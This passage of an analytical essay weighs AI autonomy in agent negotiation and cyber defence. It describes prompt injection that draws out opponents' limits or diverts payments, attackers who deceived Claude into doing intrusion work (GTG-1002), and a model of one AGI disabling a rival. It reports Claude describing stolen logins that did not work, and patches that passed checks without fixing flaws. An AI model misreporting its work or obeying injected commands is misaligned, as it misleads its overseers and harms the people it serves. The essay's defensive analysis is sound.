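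An agent may also reveal its limit. In Project Deal, one announced to the whole market that it could spend up to $100 on a bicycle. In the MIT contest, the agent that won the most value for itself used prompt injection, which hides commands in an ordinary message, to make its opponents disclose their positions. Limiting what a delegate knows can prevent this, but limiting only its authority doesn't. If the delegate knows that it may pay 85 but not that the part is worth 100, an opponent who extracts everything it knows learns only the 85 limit, which the buyer is happy for him to take as the most the part is worth. The delegate must also not accept every price within its limit, or the seller can start at 100 and lower his price in steps until it accepts 85, even if his cost is 70.

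Accepting the first offer is a different kind of mistake, because an agent can make it without exceeding its mandate. Bansal and colleagues built a simulated market in which agents for customers looked for restaurants or contractors and agents for businesses replied with offers. Across the models they tested, the customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time. Being first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so businesses would have more reason to spend money on speed than on quality, like the trading firms that race to an exchange. Requiring the agent to collect three offers, or to wait a minute before choosing, would limit its freedom but should improve the result by making speed less of an advantage, as batch auctions do.

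When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may cope better with long lists. In the meantime, a service that returns only the three best matches would limit these losses, but whoever controls it would have considerable power over which businesses get any customers.

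Businesses in the simulation also tried to manipulate the agents with invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about competitors and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. A spending limit caps what each customer can lose to such a business but doesn't stop the manipulation. The owner could block hidden commands by letting the agent read only prices, dates and quantities, but then the agent couldn't read a genuine offer to deliver later at a lower price. No mandate can fully protect an agent from manipulation and also leave it open to every unforeseen offer, because both depend on how much the other side may say.

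### One deal or many

Most of these experiments involved single bargains between strangers. Agents in the MIT contest kept no memory from one negotiation to the next, which suited the agent that used prompt injection. It won the most value but ranked in the bottom 4% of all agents on how opponents rated the experience of negotiating with it. In repeated dealings, a supplier who felt cheated could refuse to negotiate with it again.

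Repetition also changes the value of firmness. When the seller with a cost of 92 refuses 85, the buyer gains 5 by raising her offer to 95. But if other sellers hear about it and hold out for 95, she loses 2.5 in each later negotiation, so keeping to 85 pays if she expects more than two such negotiations. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private citizen because it has a reputation to protect in future cases. In a long relationship, each side also has a reason to be reasonable now because of how the other may behave later, so policy regret measures success better than ordinary regret.

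Long relationships thus reward persistence, but the company can provide it instead of the delegate. A database of past offers and a standing policy of never raising a final offer would preserve the reputation even if a new delegate handled each contract. This works less well when the relationship depends on judgement, such as deciding that a supplier who missed one delivery because of a fire is worth helping. The delegate then needs access to the history and some freedom to give up money today. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest studying how an early show of warmth affects later bargains between agents that remember each other.

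Somebody also has to decide how much the relationship with the other side matters. One Anthropic employee told his agent not to haggle, because the other traders were his colleagues and he wanted them to think he was nice. An agent trying to make as much money as possible that week would have been willing to hurt his reputation to get better deals.

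## Cyber defence: hardening in advance and responding to attacks under way

A company can't refuse to deal with an intruder the way a negotiator can walk away from a bad offer. It can harden its systems before an attack by removing weaknesses, for example by fixing faulty software or cancelling unused permissions. It can also rely on active response, which means detecting, containing and expelling an attacker during the attack.

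Hardening takes days or months, and people can test each change before using it. It mainly needs permission from whoever owns the software, who may be a volunteer outside the company. Active response has to work within seconds to hours, and it needs permission to interrupt the company's own business, for example by disconnecting a server on evidence that may turn out to be wrong. The more weaknesses a company removes in advance, the less it depends on active response.

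### Four jobs in fixing a flaw

Vulnerabilities are software flaws that attackers can use. Removing one involves four tasks: finding a suspicious piece of code, confirming that it is a real flaw, writing a patch (a correction to the code) and installing the patch on every computer that runs the software. Each task has a clear input and a clear end, so each could be a service in Drexler's sense.

People can check a reported flaw more easily than a patch. An input that crashes the program proves that the flaw exists, but no test that simple proves that a patch is right, because the patch has to stop every input that triggers the flaw and leave the rest of the program working as before.

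### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, tested the first three jobs in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. A new software release, a code change or a security alert triggered each task, as in a pipeline.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. Together, the competing systems found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37%. Patches took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

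DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each proof that a flaw exists, each patch and each assessment of an alert as a separate success. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched, although that figure includes spending on work duplicated across seven teams.

Two of the systems resembled the two sides of the argument over services. Trail of Bits divided the work into fixed steps and used language models only where ordinary tools were not good enough. Theori let its language models choose more of their own steps. Trail of Bits came second with 219 points and Theori third with 211, though Theori had been ahead before penalties for inaccurate submissions. Only 32% of Theori's patches were correct, compared with 79% for Trail of Bits.

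The result doesn't show which design is better, because both systems stopped working partway through the final. Team Atlanta won with 393 points, largely because its system kept running to the end. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

They also gave two simpler patching agents a proof of each flaw and had people review their patches. Of the patches that passed all the automatic checks, 38% from one agent and 46% from the other were wrong. Some of the wrong patches limited how many times a loop could run but didn't fix the reason it never ended. The agents used a model from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But at those rates, a maintainer has to read every patch that passes the checks to find the roughly 40% that are wrong.

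The 2025 final had no live opponent trying to get around the patches, whereas systems in DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, attacked one another's software. The 2025 contest is good evidence that bounded, autonomous systems can do much of the hardening, but it provides no evidence about what happens when an attacker studies the hardened software.

### The programmes of 2026

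The contest finalists went on to find 83 flaws in real software by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A much larger effort began in April 2026, when Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 150 more organisations joined in June.

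Anthropic has also used its models to search open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Its public record, as of 2 November 2026, shows how far the flaws have got:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
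| Patched | 629 |

Some of the reported flaws may be false alarms, because Anthropic (2026) sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside review. Outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the total, and found that about 94% of those were real.

Patching has fallen further behind. In June, the Atlantic Council found 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches in the same record. The number of reported but unpatched flaws has since roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers released about 25 patches a week over that period, and at that rate the backlog would take more than three years to clear. The true rate may be higher, since maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it.

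Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objects that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust its figures, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic now publishes the details of each flaw once its disclosure period ends, and posts a digital fingerprint of them in advance so outsiders can check that it hasn't altered them. This partly answers the objection but doesn't show how Mythos compares with other models.

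OpenAI and Google run similar programmes. OpenAI introduced Codex Security in March 2026. It identifies likely threats to a project, looks for flaws, tests suspected ones in an isolated copy and proposes patches for people to review. OpenAI said that in 30 days it had scanned 1.2 million code changes and found 792 critical flaws and 10,561 at the next level of severity down. Google's Big Sleep finds flaws, and its CodeMender writes patches. In October 2025 Google reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that its researchers had reviewed every one. Each company is describing its own product, but all three have divided the work into a series of limited tasks, with people involved near the end.

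### Where the chain stalls

In October 2025, Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, predicted that AI would reveal more flaws than people could deal with (The Independent, *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*). By May 2026, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Companies' security response teams have told VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, that they are overwhelmed too.

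Companies that own their code can patch it faster because they don't have to persuade outsiders to accept each change. Anthropic says that customers using a less capable model than Mythos patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week. The comparison is rough, because their flaws may have been easier to fix, but it suggests that much of the delay comes from waiting for someone with the authority and time to approve a patch. Giving the AI that finds flaws more autonomy would only add to the backlog.

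Software users then have to install the patch, and publishing it can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Suppose the number of users without the patch halves every ten days. If attackers need five days to learn how to exploit the flaw, about 71% of users will still be exposed by then. Automatic updates would help, and most phones already have them. Hospitals and factories are slower to install patches because a faulty update could stop equipment they depend on.

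### Removing whole classes of flaw

Hardening can prevent many flaws at once. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. The languages C and C++ allow such errors, while Rust and other memory-safe languages prevent most of them automatically.

Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages around 2019, and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. Google estimates that its Rust code has about 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is imprecise because it is based on a single flaw in five million lines, which Google caught before release. Attackers have also had longer to study the older code. Still, even if the true Rust rate were 50 times higher,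 it would be only 10 per million. Memory-safe languages don't prevent other mistakes, such as a missing password check.

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps other programs separate. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification, and a small, trusted program checked every step. If the proof's assumptions hold, whole categories of attack on that code can't succeed, regardless of the attacker's skill.

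The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware works as described, that the compiler translates the C code correctly, and that some low-level code and the start-up code are correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The proof doesn't cover the programs that run on top of seL4, or an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. The specification could also leave out something important, such as secrets leaking through the timing of operations.

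It took about 20 person-years, including building the methods and tools. At the same rate, verifying Wireshark, a network analysis program of 4.9 million lines from the DARPA contest, would take over 11,000 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this, though people would still have to decide what to prove. Writing a proof is a bounded task, and nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

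### How much time an attack leaves

Security companies publish most of the figures on attackers' speed, and they profit when customers feel rushed. They also see only the attacks that they or their customers detect. Google's security company Mandiant estimated that the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 was negative, meaning that on average the attacks began before a patch existed. Even a perfect system for writing and installing patches would have been too late for many of them.

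CrowdStrike, another security company, measures how long criminals take to move from the first computer they enter to a second one. The average was 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case in 2025 took 27 seconds. In the earlier example of the intrusion pipeline, the engineer needed 20 minutes to reach her computer and understand the situation. If the alarm woke her as soon as the intruder got in, she would have nine minutes left to respond in the average 2025 case, but in the fastest case the intruder would already have reached a second computer.

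These figures make a strong case for letting some system act without approval. They don't show that it has to plan, because disconnecting one computer may be enough to stop the intruder from reaching the next.

### Automated playbooks

Many companies already automate such responses with playbooks, which are standing policies written as software. For example, when an employee reports a suspicious email, a playbook can extract the link, check it against a list of known malicious sites and delete copies of the email from other employees' inboxes. If anyone has already clicked the link, the playbook resets that person's password and opens a case for the security staff.

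Staff can test a playbook on old cases before relying on it, and can see which rule caused each action. But a playbook written for malicious links does nothing about an email that persuades an accountant to change a supplier's bank details. A language model can make the playbook more flexible by assessing whether such an email looks suspicious, while the playbook still limits what the system may do in response.

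### Trials of defence agents

Agents that choose their own responses could handle attacks that nobody has written a playbook for. Defence researchers from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have tested such agents in a series of contests called CAGE. The second, in 2022, simulated a network of 13 computers. The defending program could examine a computer, remove malicious software, set up decoys or restore a computer from a clean copy. It lost 1 point for each restoration, because restoring a computer interrupted the user's work, and 10 points for every step in which the attacker disrupted the most important server. Restoring a computer was therefore worthwhile if doing so had more than a 10% chance of preventing one such step.

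Competitors faced two main scripted attackers, one that headed straight for the server and one that explored the network more widely. A leading entry used the attacker's first few moves to tell which one it was facing, then switched to a policy trained against that attacker. This worked well in the contest, where episodes were short and the attackers never came up with new tactics. A real intruder could imitate one style at first and then change to another.

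*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested more realistic opponents by setting language-model agents against each other in simulated networks. Depending on the network, the attacking agents succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases without defenders and 0% to 55% with defending agents. In a simulated military network, a defender using Claude Opus 4.6 contained the attack in 48 minutes without losing any of the 15 computers. In a company network, the same defender tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of computers lost by 45%.

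A smaller model detected the attacker in the company network after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. Intruders take 29 minutes on average to reach a second computer, according to CrowdStrike, so this difference in speed could matter more than general ability. Alias Robotics, which owns the smaller model, sells such systems and so has an interest in the result.

The attackers always moved between computers by using login credentials, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* identifies the quality of monitoring as the critical factor. A company could make that movement harder and improve its monitoring without an agent, by limiting what each account can reach and recording every login. The trial compared defending agents with having no defender, rather than with a well-designed set of playbooks, which would have been a tougher comparison. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that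 active response helps, but weak evidence that the responder has to be an agent.

### When the response does the damage

An automatic response can do harm even when there is no attack. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update meant to help detect new attacks, and it crashed what Microsoft estimated were 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. If the company had first sent the update to a random 1% of those computers and waited for problems, about 85,000 would have crashed. Testing any urgent defence delays protection, though, and the other 99% would have gone without the new protection during the wait.

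Defence agents can also leave gaps while appearing to do well. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the company's agent changed passwords and blocked thousands of login attempts in a simulated network, but made a configuration error.

An attacker can also trigger the response on purpose. Many companies lock an account after several wrong passwords. If the limit is five and a company has 2,000 employees, anyone with a list of their usernames can lock them all out with 10,000 guesses. At 100 guesses a second, this takes less than two minutes. The company could cap automatic lockouts at 20 an hour and call an engineer after that. But an intruder who knows about the cap could use it up by locking out 20 employees, then break into another account that the system would no longer lock automatically.

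A better response might be to increase the delay with each new password guess on an account, which hinders the attacker but barely affects an employee who mistypes once. An agent that chooses its own responses needs such limits at least as much as a playbook does.

### What AI attackers can do to a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives results for two ranges. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company, in 6 of 10 attempts, and the second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Neither range had active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI didn't penalise the models for actions that would have set off alarms.

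AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with strong access controls, encrypted internal traffic and software that automatically looks for attacks on each computer. The designers left no deliberate way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that they spent five months on the range and that a model solved it the first time they used it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that, in results published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

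Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A network setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. No human or AI defender responded to the attack, and the network was small and had no real users. An earlier outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, had found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

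The result is still relevant despite the set-up error, since real companies make such errors too. Zero Energy tests hardening and automatic protection without a responder, and these defences weren't enough against these models. An NCSC official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* warned that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

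A responder would have had plenty of time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If a security team had a 10% chance of catching the attacker in each hour, GPT-6 Astra would escape detection about 1% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra about 20%. A later model that needed only five hours would escape the same team 59% of the time.

AI attackers may also be easy to notice. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested models in several simulated networks, found that the models were unreliable over long attacks and left warning signs when defences were active. Newer models may leave fewer signs, particularly if their developers or users train them against defenders.

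Planning did help the models attack Zero Energy. Help Net Security reports that they spent many hours forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. But their goal was to obtain one administrator's password data, and the task ended when they had it. They were goal-directed agents with a bounded task, which Drexler's model allows.

### The decisions people kept in GTG-1002

Attackers may divide an operation into small tasks for an AI model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers misled Claude into believing it was doing legitimate security testing, and their software split the work into many small technical tasks for it.

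Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, often making several requests a second, and that people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each campaign. They chose the targets and approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen login details and the final choice of what to take. Claude sometimes reported obtaining login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

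This is close to Drexler's division between tactical and strategic decisions, and no regulator or safety policy required the attackers to adopt it. They may have kept these decisions because they didn't trust Claude, in which case better models could lead them to hand over more. But they had little speed left to gain. If people made six decisions in a three-day campaign and took ten minutes over each, handing over those decisions would save an hour, or about 1.4% of the time.

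Outside researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too little technical detail to check its account. The company sells both the model involved and AI for defence, so the percentages are best treated as its own estimate. If they are roughly right, the campaign is evidence that a hostile group can get most of the benefit of AI by giving it bounded tasks and having people make a few choices.

### What each defensive job needs

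Different parts of cyber defence need different properties:

| Job | Autonomy | Persistence | Open-ended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws | Yes, because there are too many for people | Little; a record of what it has checked | No |
| Writing patches | For drafts; owners still approve the result | Little | No |
| Installing patches | Yes, in stages with a way to reverse them | Little | No |
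| Containing a familiar attack | Yes, often within minutes | Some; the events of that attack | No |
| Tracking an intruder who changes methods | Yes, for small and reversible actions | Yes, possibly for months | No |
| Deciding what the company can afford to lose | No | Yes; people remember earlier choices | No |

Tracking an intruder is the hardest of these jobs to do with fixed services, because playbooks can't list every useful search. An agent with a bounded task may do better, though nobody seems to have tested one against a good pipeline when both have the same records. The pipeline could also run such an agent for one investigation at a time and store its findings for the next.

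An instruction to keep intruders out has no natural end, but a company can still limit the agent to one network, a fixed set of permissions and a month at a time. Removing those limits would mostly let the agent act outside the network, for example by breaking into the computers where an intruder has stored stolen files and deleting them. US law generally forbids companies from doing this, and the computers may belong to another victim whom the intruder is using as cover.

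Governments can sometimes act on other people's computers, but even then the task can have set limits. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a court order to remove hidden access tools that hackers had left on hundreds of email servers in the United States. It deleted the tools the order covered but left the owners to patch the servers and search them for other malicious software.

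## How the balance of offence and defence bears on the need for autonomy

A company that lets many intrusions through may need systems that respond within seconds, at any hour, without human approval, while a company that prevents nearly all intrusions rarely does. International relations scholars study a similar question, the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent one.

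### What the balance measures

In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis described two parts of the balance: how much attackers and defenders each achieve with what they spend, and how much a side gains by striking first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) call the article foundational in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* Jervis argued that countries feel more threatened by one another when attacking is easy. Spending affects how many attacks get through, while a first-strike advantage makes it risky to stop and think.

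Critics object that offence-defence theory has no agreed definition of the balance and nobody can measure it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann respond by defining the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $6 million to overcome $2 million of defences, the ratio is three to one.

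But Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because the attacker can go round it. In cyber conflict, it is also unclear what to measure. Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, asks what would happen if AI made all cyber activity much cheaper. Defenders would save more because they now spend more, but attackers could use their savings to attack more often. Those attacks might steal more data but cause fewer long outages of critical systems. The balance is therefore more useful for comparing particular attacks and defences than for describing a whole field.

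### One hundred flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe model an attacker and a defender searching the same software for flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given one with probability q. The attacker can use a flaw only if he finds it and the defender doesn't, so on average he has 100q(1 − q) usable flaws.

At q = 0.1, each side finds ten flaws, but only one in common, so the attacker has nine that the defender missed. At q = 0.5, each finds 50, with 25 in common, so the attacker has 25 left. At q = 0.9, each finds 90, with 81 in common, and the attacker again has nine. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of armies defending a border, where small forces leave gaps and large ones can cover the whole line.

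They doubt that missile defence works this way. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. About 9% of the missiles get through, so if both sides fire ten times as much, the number reaching the ship rises on average from 0.9 out of ten to nine out of 100. The ship probably can't put enough interceptors in the sky to close every gap.

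Even in software, the defender may gain the advantage only very late, because one flaw can be enough for an intruder. At q = 0.9, the intruder has at least one usable flaw in more than 99.9% of cases. At q = 0.99, the chance is still about 63%. If the 100 flaws are instead spread evenly across three layers of defence and the intruder needs a usable flaw in each, the chance at q = 0.99 falls to about 2%.

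In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the two sides may find the same flaws more often when they use automated tools than when they rely on people, which would favour the defender. If both sides ran the same tool and found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have none left to exploit once the defender had patched them all.

### When patches arrive late

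A flaw stays usable until someone patches it, but the calculation so far treats it as harmless once the defender finds it. Suppose both sides find flaws at a steady rate for ten weeks, and the attacker strikes at the end. If patching a flaw takes two weeks, the defender has fixed only the flaws it found in the first eight weeks, or 80% of its discoveries. If patching takes five weeks, it has fixed half. When the defender has fixed a share s of its discoveries, the attacker has 100q(1 − sq) usable flaws.

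| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if patching is immediate | If it takes two weeks | If it takes five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 50 |

With a two-week delay, further searching eventually helps the defender, but the attacker still has 20 flaws when both sides have found everything. With a five-week delay, further searching never helps the defender. In general, the attacker's total starts to fall at q = 1/(2s), so it never falls if the defender fixes half its discoveries or fewer.

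In Anthropic's public record, maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported open-source flaws. At that rate, the attacker in the model would have about 80 usable flaws once each side had found 90% of the flaws. The record may omit some patches, but the patch rate would have to be about four times as high before more searching by both sides could start to favour the defender.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. Lohn expects AI to increase the amount and complexity of the code that defenders must protect, and according to an article in War on the Rocks, AI-assisted programming will produce some insecure code. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than developers introduce them.

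Waiting for a person's approval is part of the patching delay. If quicker approval cut the delay from five weeks to two, the number of flaws an attacker could use at q = 0.9 would fall from about 50 to 25. This is a good reason to automate more of the approval, but a program that tests and installs patches is a bounded service rather than an autonomous, goal-directed agent. Lohn recommends paying for software that can accept a patch without shutting down, which would also save time.

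### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a more extreme contest in a draft about what they call the polarity problem, which is whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. In their model, the first AGI to become powerful plans an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival develops later and tries to complete a defence in time. Let A be the time needed to develop the attack, D the time needed to develop the defence, and L the rival's lag. The attack succeeds if

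A < L + D.

A defender that prepares as quickly as its attacker therefore still loses, because it starts later.

Now suppose the defender's system must wait a time H for people to approve its defence. The attack succeeds if A is less than L + D + H, so the wait changes the result only if the defence would otherwise have finished before the attack by less than H. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the attack takes about 30 units of time, the lag is about 15 and the defence takes about three. With the uncertainty they assume and no wait, the attack has a 0.3% chance of success. If the units are days, a one-week wait raises that to about 13%, and a two-week wait to about 68%. In their other example, the lag is about 60 and the attack takes about six. The defender almost certainly loses even with no wait, so giving its system more autonomy wouldn't save it.

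If both sides must wait equally long for approval, H cancels out of the inequality. Two governments could therefore keep people in charge without putting either at a disadvantage, provided each could check that the other was waiting, since an attacker who ignored the agreement would gain the whole of H.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider whether the first AGI would choose to attack. It has less reason to attack if failure would cost it trade or provoke retaliation, or if it isn't sure that it is ahead. Having more rivals also makes an attack less attractive, because the attacker has to beat all of them. If it has an independent 90% chance of beating each of five rivals, its chance of beating them all is 59%.

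The model assumes that power-seeking AGIs already exist, so it can't show that competition requires anyone to build them. It also treats the contest as a single round that ends in complete success or failure. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein advise against using it for a conflict between AI and humanity, which they think would look more like a conventional war. The model's useful lesson for a network defender is that a head start can matter more than a fast response.

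### Defence prepared in advance

Drexler relies on such a head start in his 2019 report. He argues that superintelligent services can exist before anyone builds a general agent with goals of its own. People could use those services to prepare defences, unopposed and with far more resources than a later agent would have. When a dangerous agent appeared, it would face defences that could already contain it. In the race model, the defender would then have a lead of L, and the attacker would succeed only if A + L were less than D.

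Wei Dai objected that there may be no period in which defences can be prepared unopposed, because as soon as powerful services exist, somebody could connect them to form an agent or use them to design one. Drexler says that agents offer no compelling value, but Dai thought the chance to take over before the defences were ready might be a compelling reason to build one.

Rohin Shah suggested Drexler would reply that an agent wouldn't be much more capable than the services. Dai answered that in that case Drexler wouldn't need a special plan for defending against agents. Shah then said agents might come later because the training methods of the time produced systems that optimised over limited periods, and nobody clearly knew how to produce one that planned very far ahead. Dai proposed connecting a service that makes long-term plans to another that carries them out. Shah agreed that this was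 an important crux, and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to oblige everyone to accept his position.

Events since 2019 have supported Dai's view on timing. Developers already build agents from the same language models that provide services. These are not the superintelligent agents in the argument, but they make a long gap between services and agents seem less likely.

Greater resources could help a defender who has no head start. If the attacker finds half of the 100 flaws and the defender finds 99%, the attacker is left with an average of 0.5 usable flaws, compared with 25 when both find half. But this again assumes the defender patches everything it finds. With a five-week patching delay, the attacker would have about 25 even against this defender. Drexler's plan therefore depends on installing defences as well as inventing them, and many of the people who would have to install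 them don't work for whoever has the best AI.

### What recent forecasts disagree about

Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), doesn't think AI will favour one side in every kind of cyber conflict. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, he collects nine existing arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and lists 44 ways he expects AI to affect cyber conflict. He considers how AI would change each argument without judging whether it was right in the first place, so the study is more a survey of AI's possible effects than a measurement of them.

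Lohn does see a way for defenders to gain more than attackers. Much of defenders' work, such as checking settings and reading alerts, is routine but has to be reliable, and AI could do more of it. Defenders also design the systems that attackers must get through. They can slow suspicious connections, or require a person to confirm before a program deletes critical files. An attacker may have to use a smaller model or send less data to avoid setting off an alarm. But he expects attackers to gain at the strategic level, because they could prepare attacks in time for a crisis and quickly replace methods that defenders had discovered.

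In *Tipping the Scales*, a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Caleb Withers finds that AI has so far helped defenders, but he worries that more autonomous systems could tip the balance towards attackers. Human planning often slows cyberattacks today, which gives defenders time without any effort on their part. Sufficiently capable AI could remove that delay.

In May 2025 Lohn wrote that layered defences looked promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises his more pessimistic warning that December, that such defences break down against attackers who adapt and work at large scale. In the example with three layers, an intruder has about a 2% chance against one company, but an intruder who can cheaply attack 1,000 companies with different flaws will get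 into about 20. Layers may still protect a particular company well while failing to protect the economy as a whole.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might give a state a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys another country's critical infrastructure, or help it find the submarines and mobile launchers on which nuclear deterrence depends. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and intervened, partly because a country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. Both claims are hard to test because they concern weapons or AI systems that don't yet exist.

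Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the attacker's advantage would also deter any state from seeking AI dominance on its own, because rivals could fairly easily sabotage its AI projects with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. This form of deterrence doesn't obviously require autonomous retaliation. If a rival's project takes months, leaders have time to watch it, send warnings and decide what to do. A sudden jump in AI abilities could remove that time, and a state that expected one would have more reason to delegate the decision to an AI system.

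### When waiting for a person costs most

The models and forecasts suggest three conditions under which a defender loses a lot by waiting for approval. Suppose n attacks a year get past prevention, and each would do damage D if nobody responded. A share w of that damage happens before a person can act, and a share r of what happens in that time can't be undone. A system that acts without approval then saves at most

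n × w × r × D

a year, which the defender can compare with the cost of the system's mistakes. Because the terms multiply, autonomy is worth little if any of them is close to zero. It is most valuable when prevention is incomplete, attacks finish before people can act and the damage is permanent. It matters least when prevention is cheap or the defender can delay the attack.

An attack that destroys a hospital's files can meet all three conditions. If malicious software starts on one of 2,000 computers and the number infected doubles every minute, it will infect all of them in 11 minutes, while an engineer needs 20 minutes to respond. A program that disconnected the infected part of the network after three minutes would limit the infection to about eight computers. If such an attack gets through once in ten years and would do $20 million of damage, half of it permanent, an automatic response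 could save up to $1 million a year.

The hospital has a strong case for autonomy, but a standing policy can provide it. The policy would list the machines the program may disconnect, leaving out those that keep patients alive. The staff can also reduce the need for a fast response. Offline copies of the files would make less of the damage permanent, and a server that required confirmation before changing more than 1,000 files an hour would give the engineer time to arrive. An intruder who gained control of the server might switch off that limit, but he couldn't reach the offline copies.

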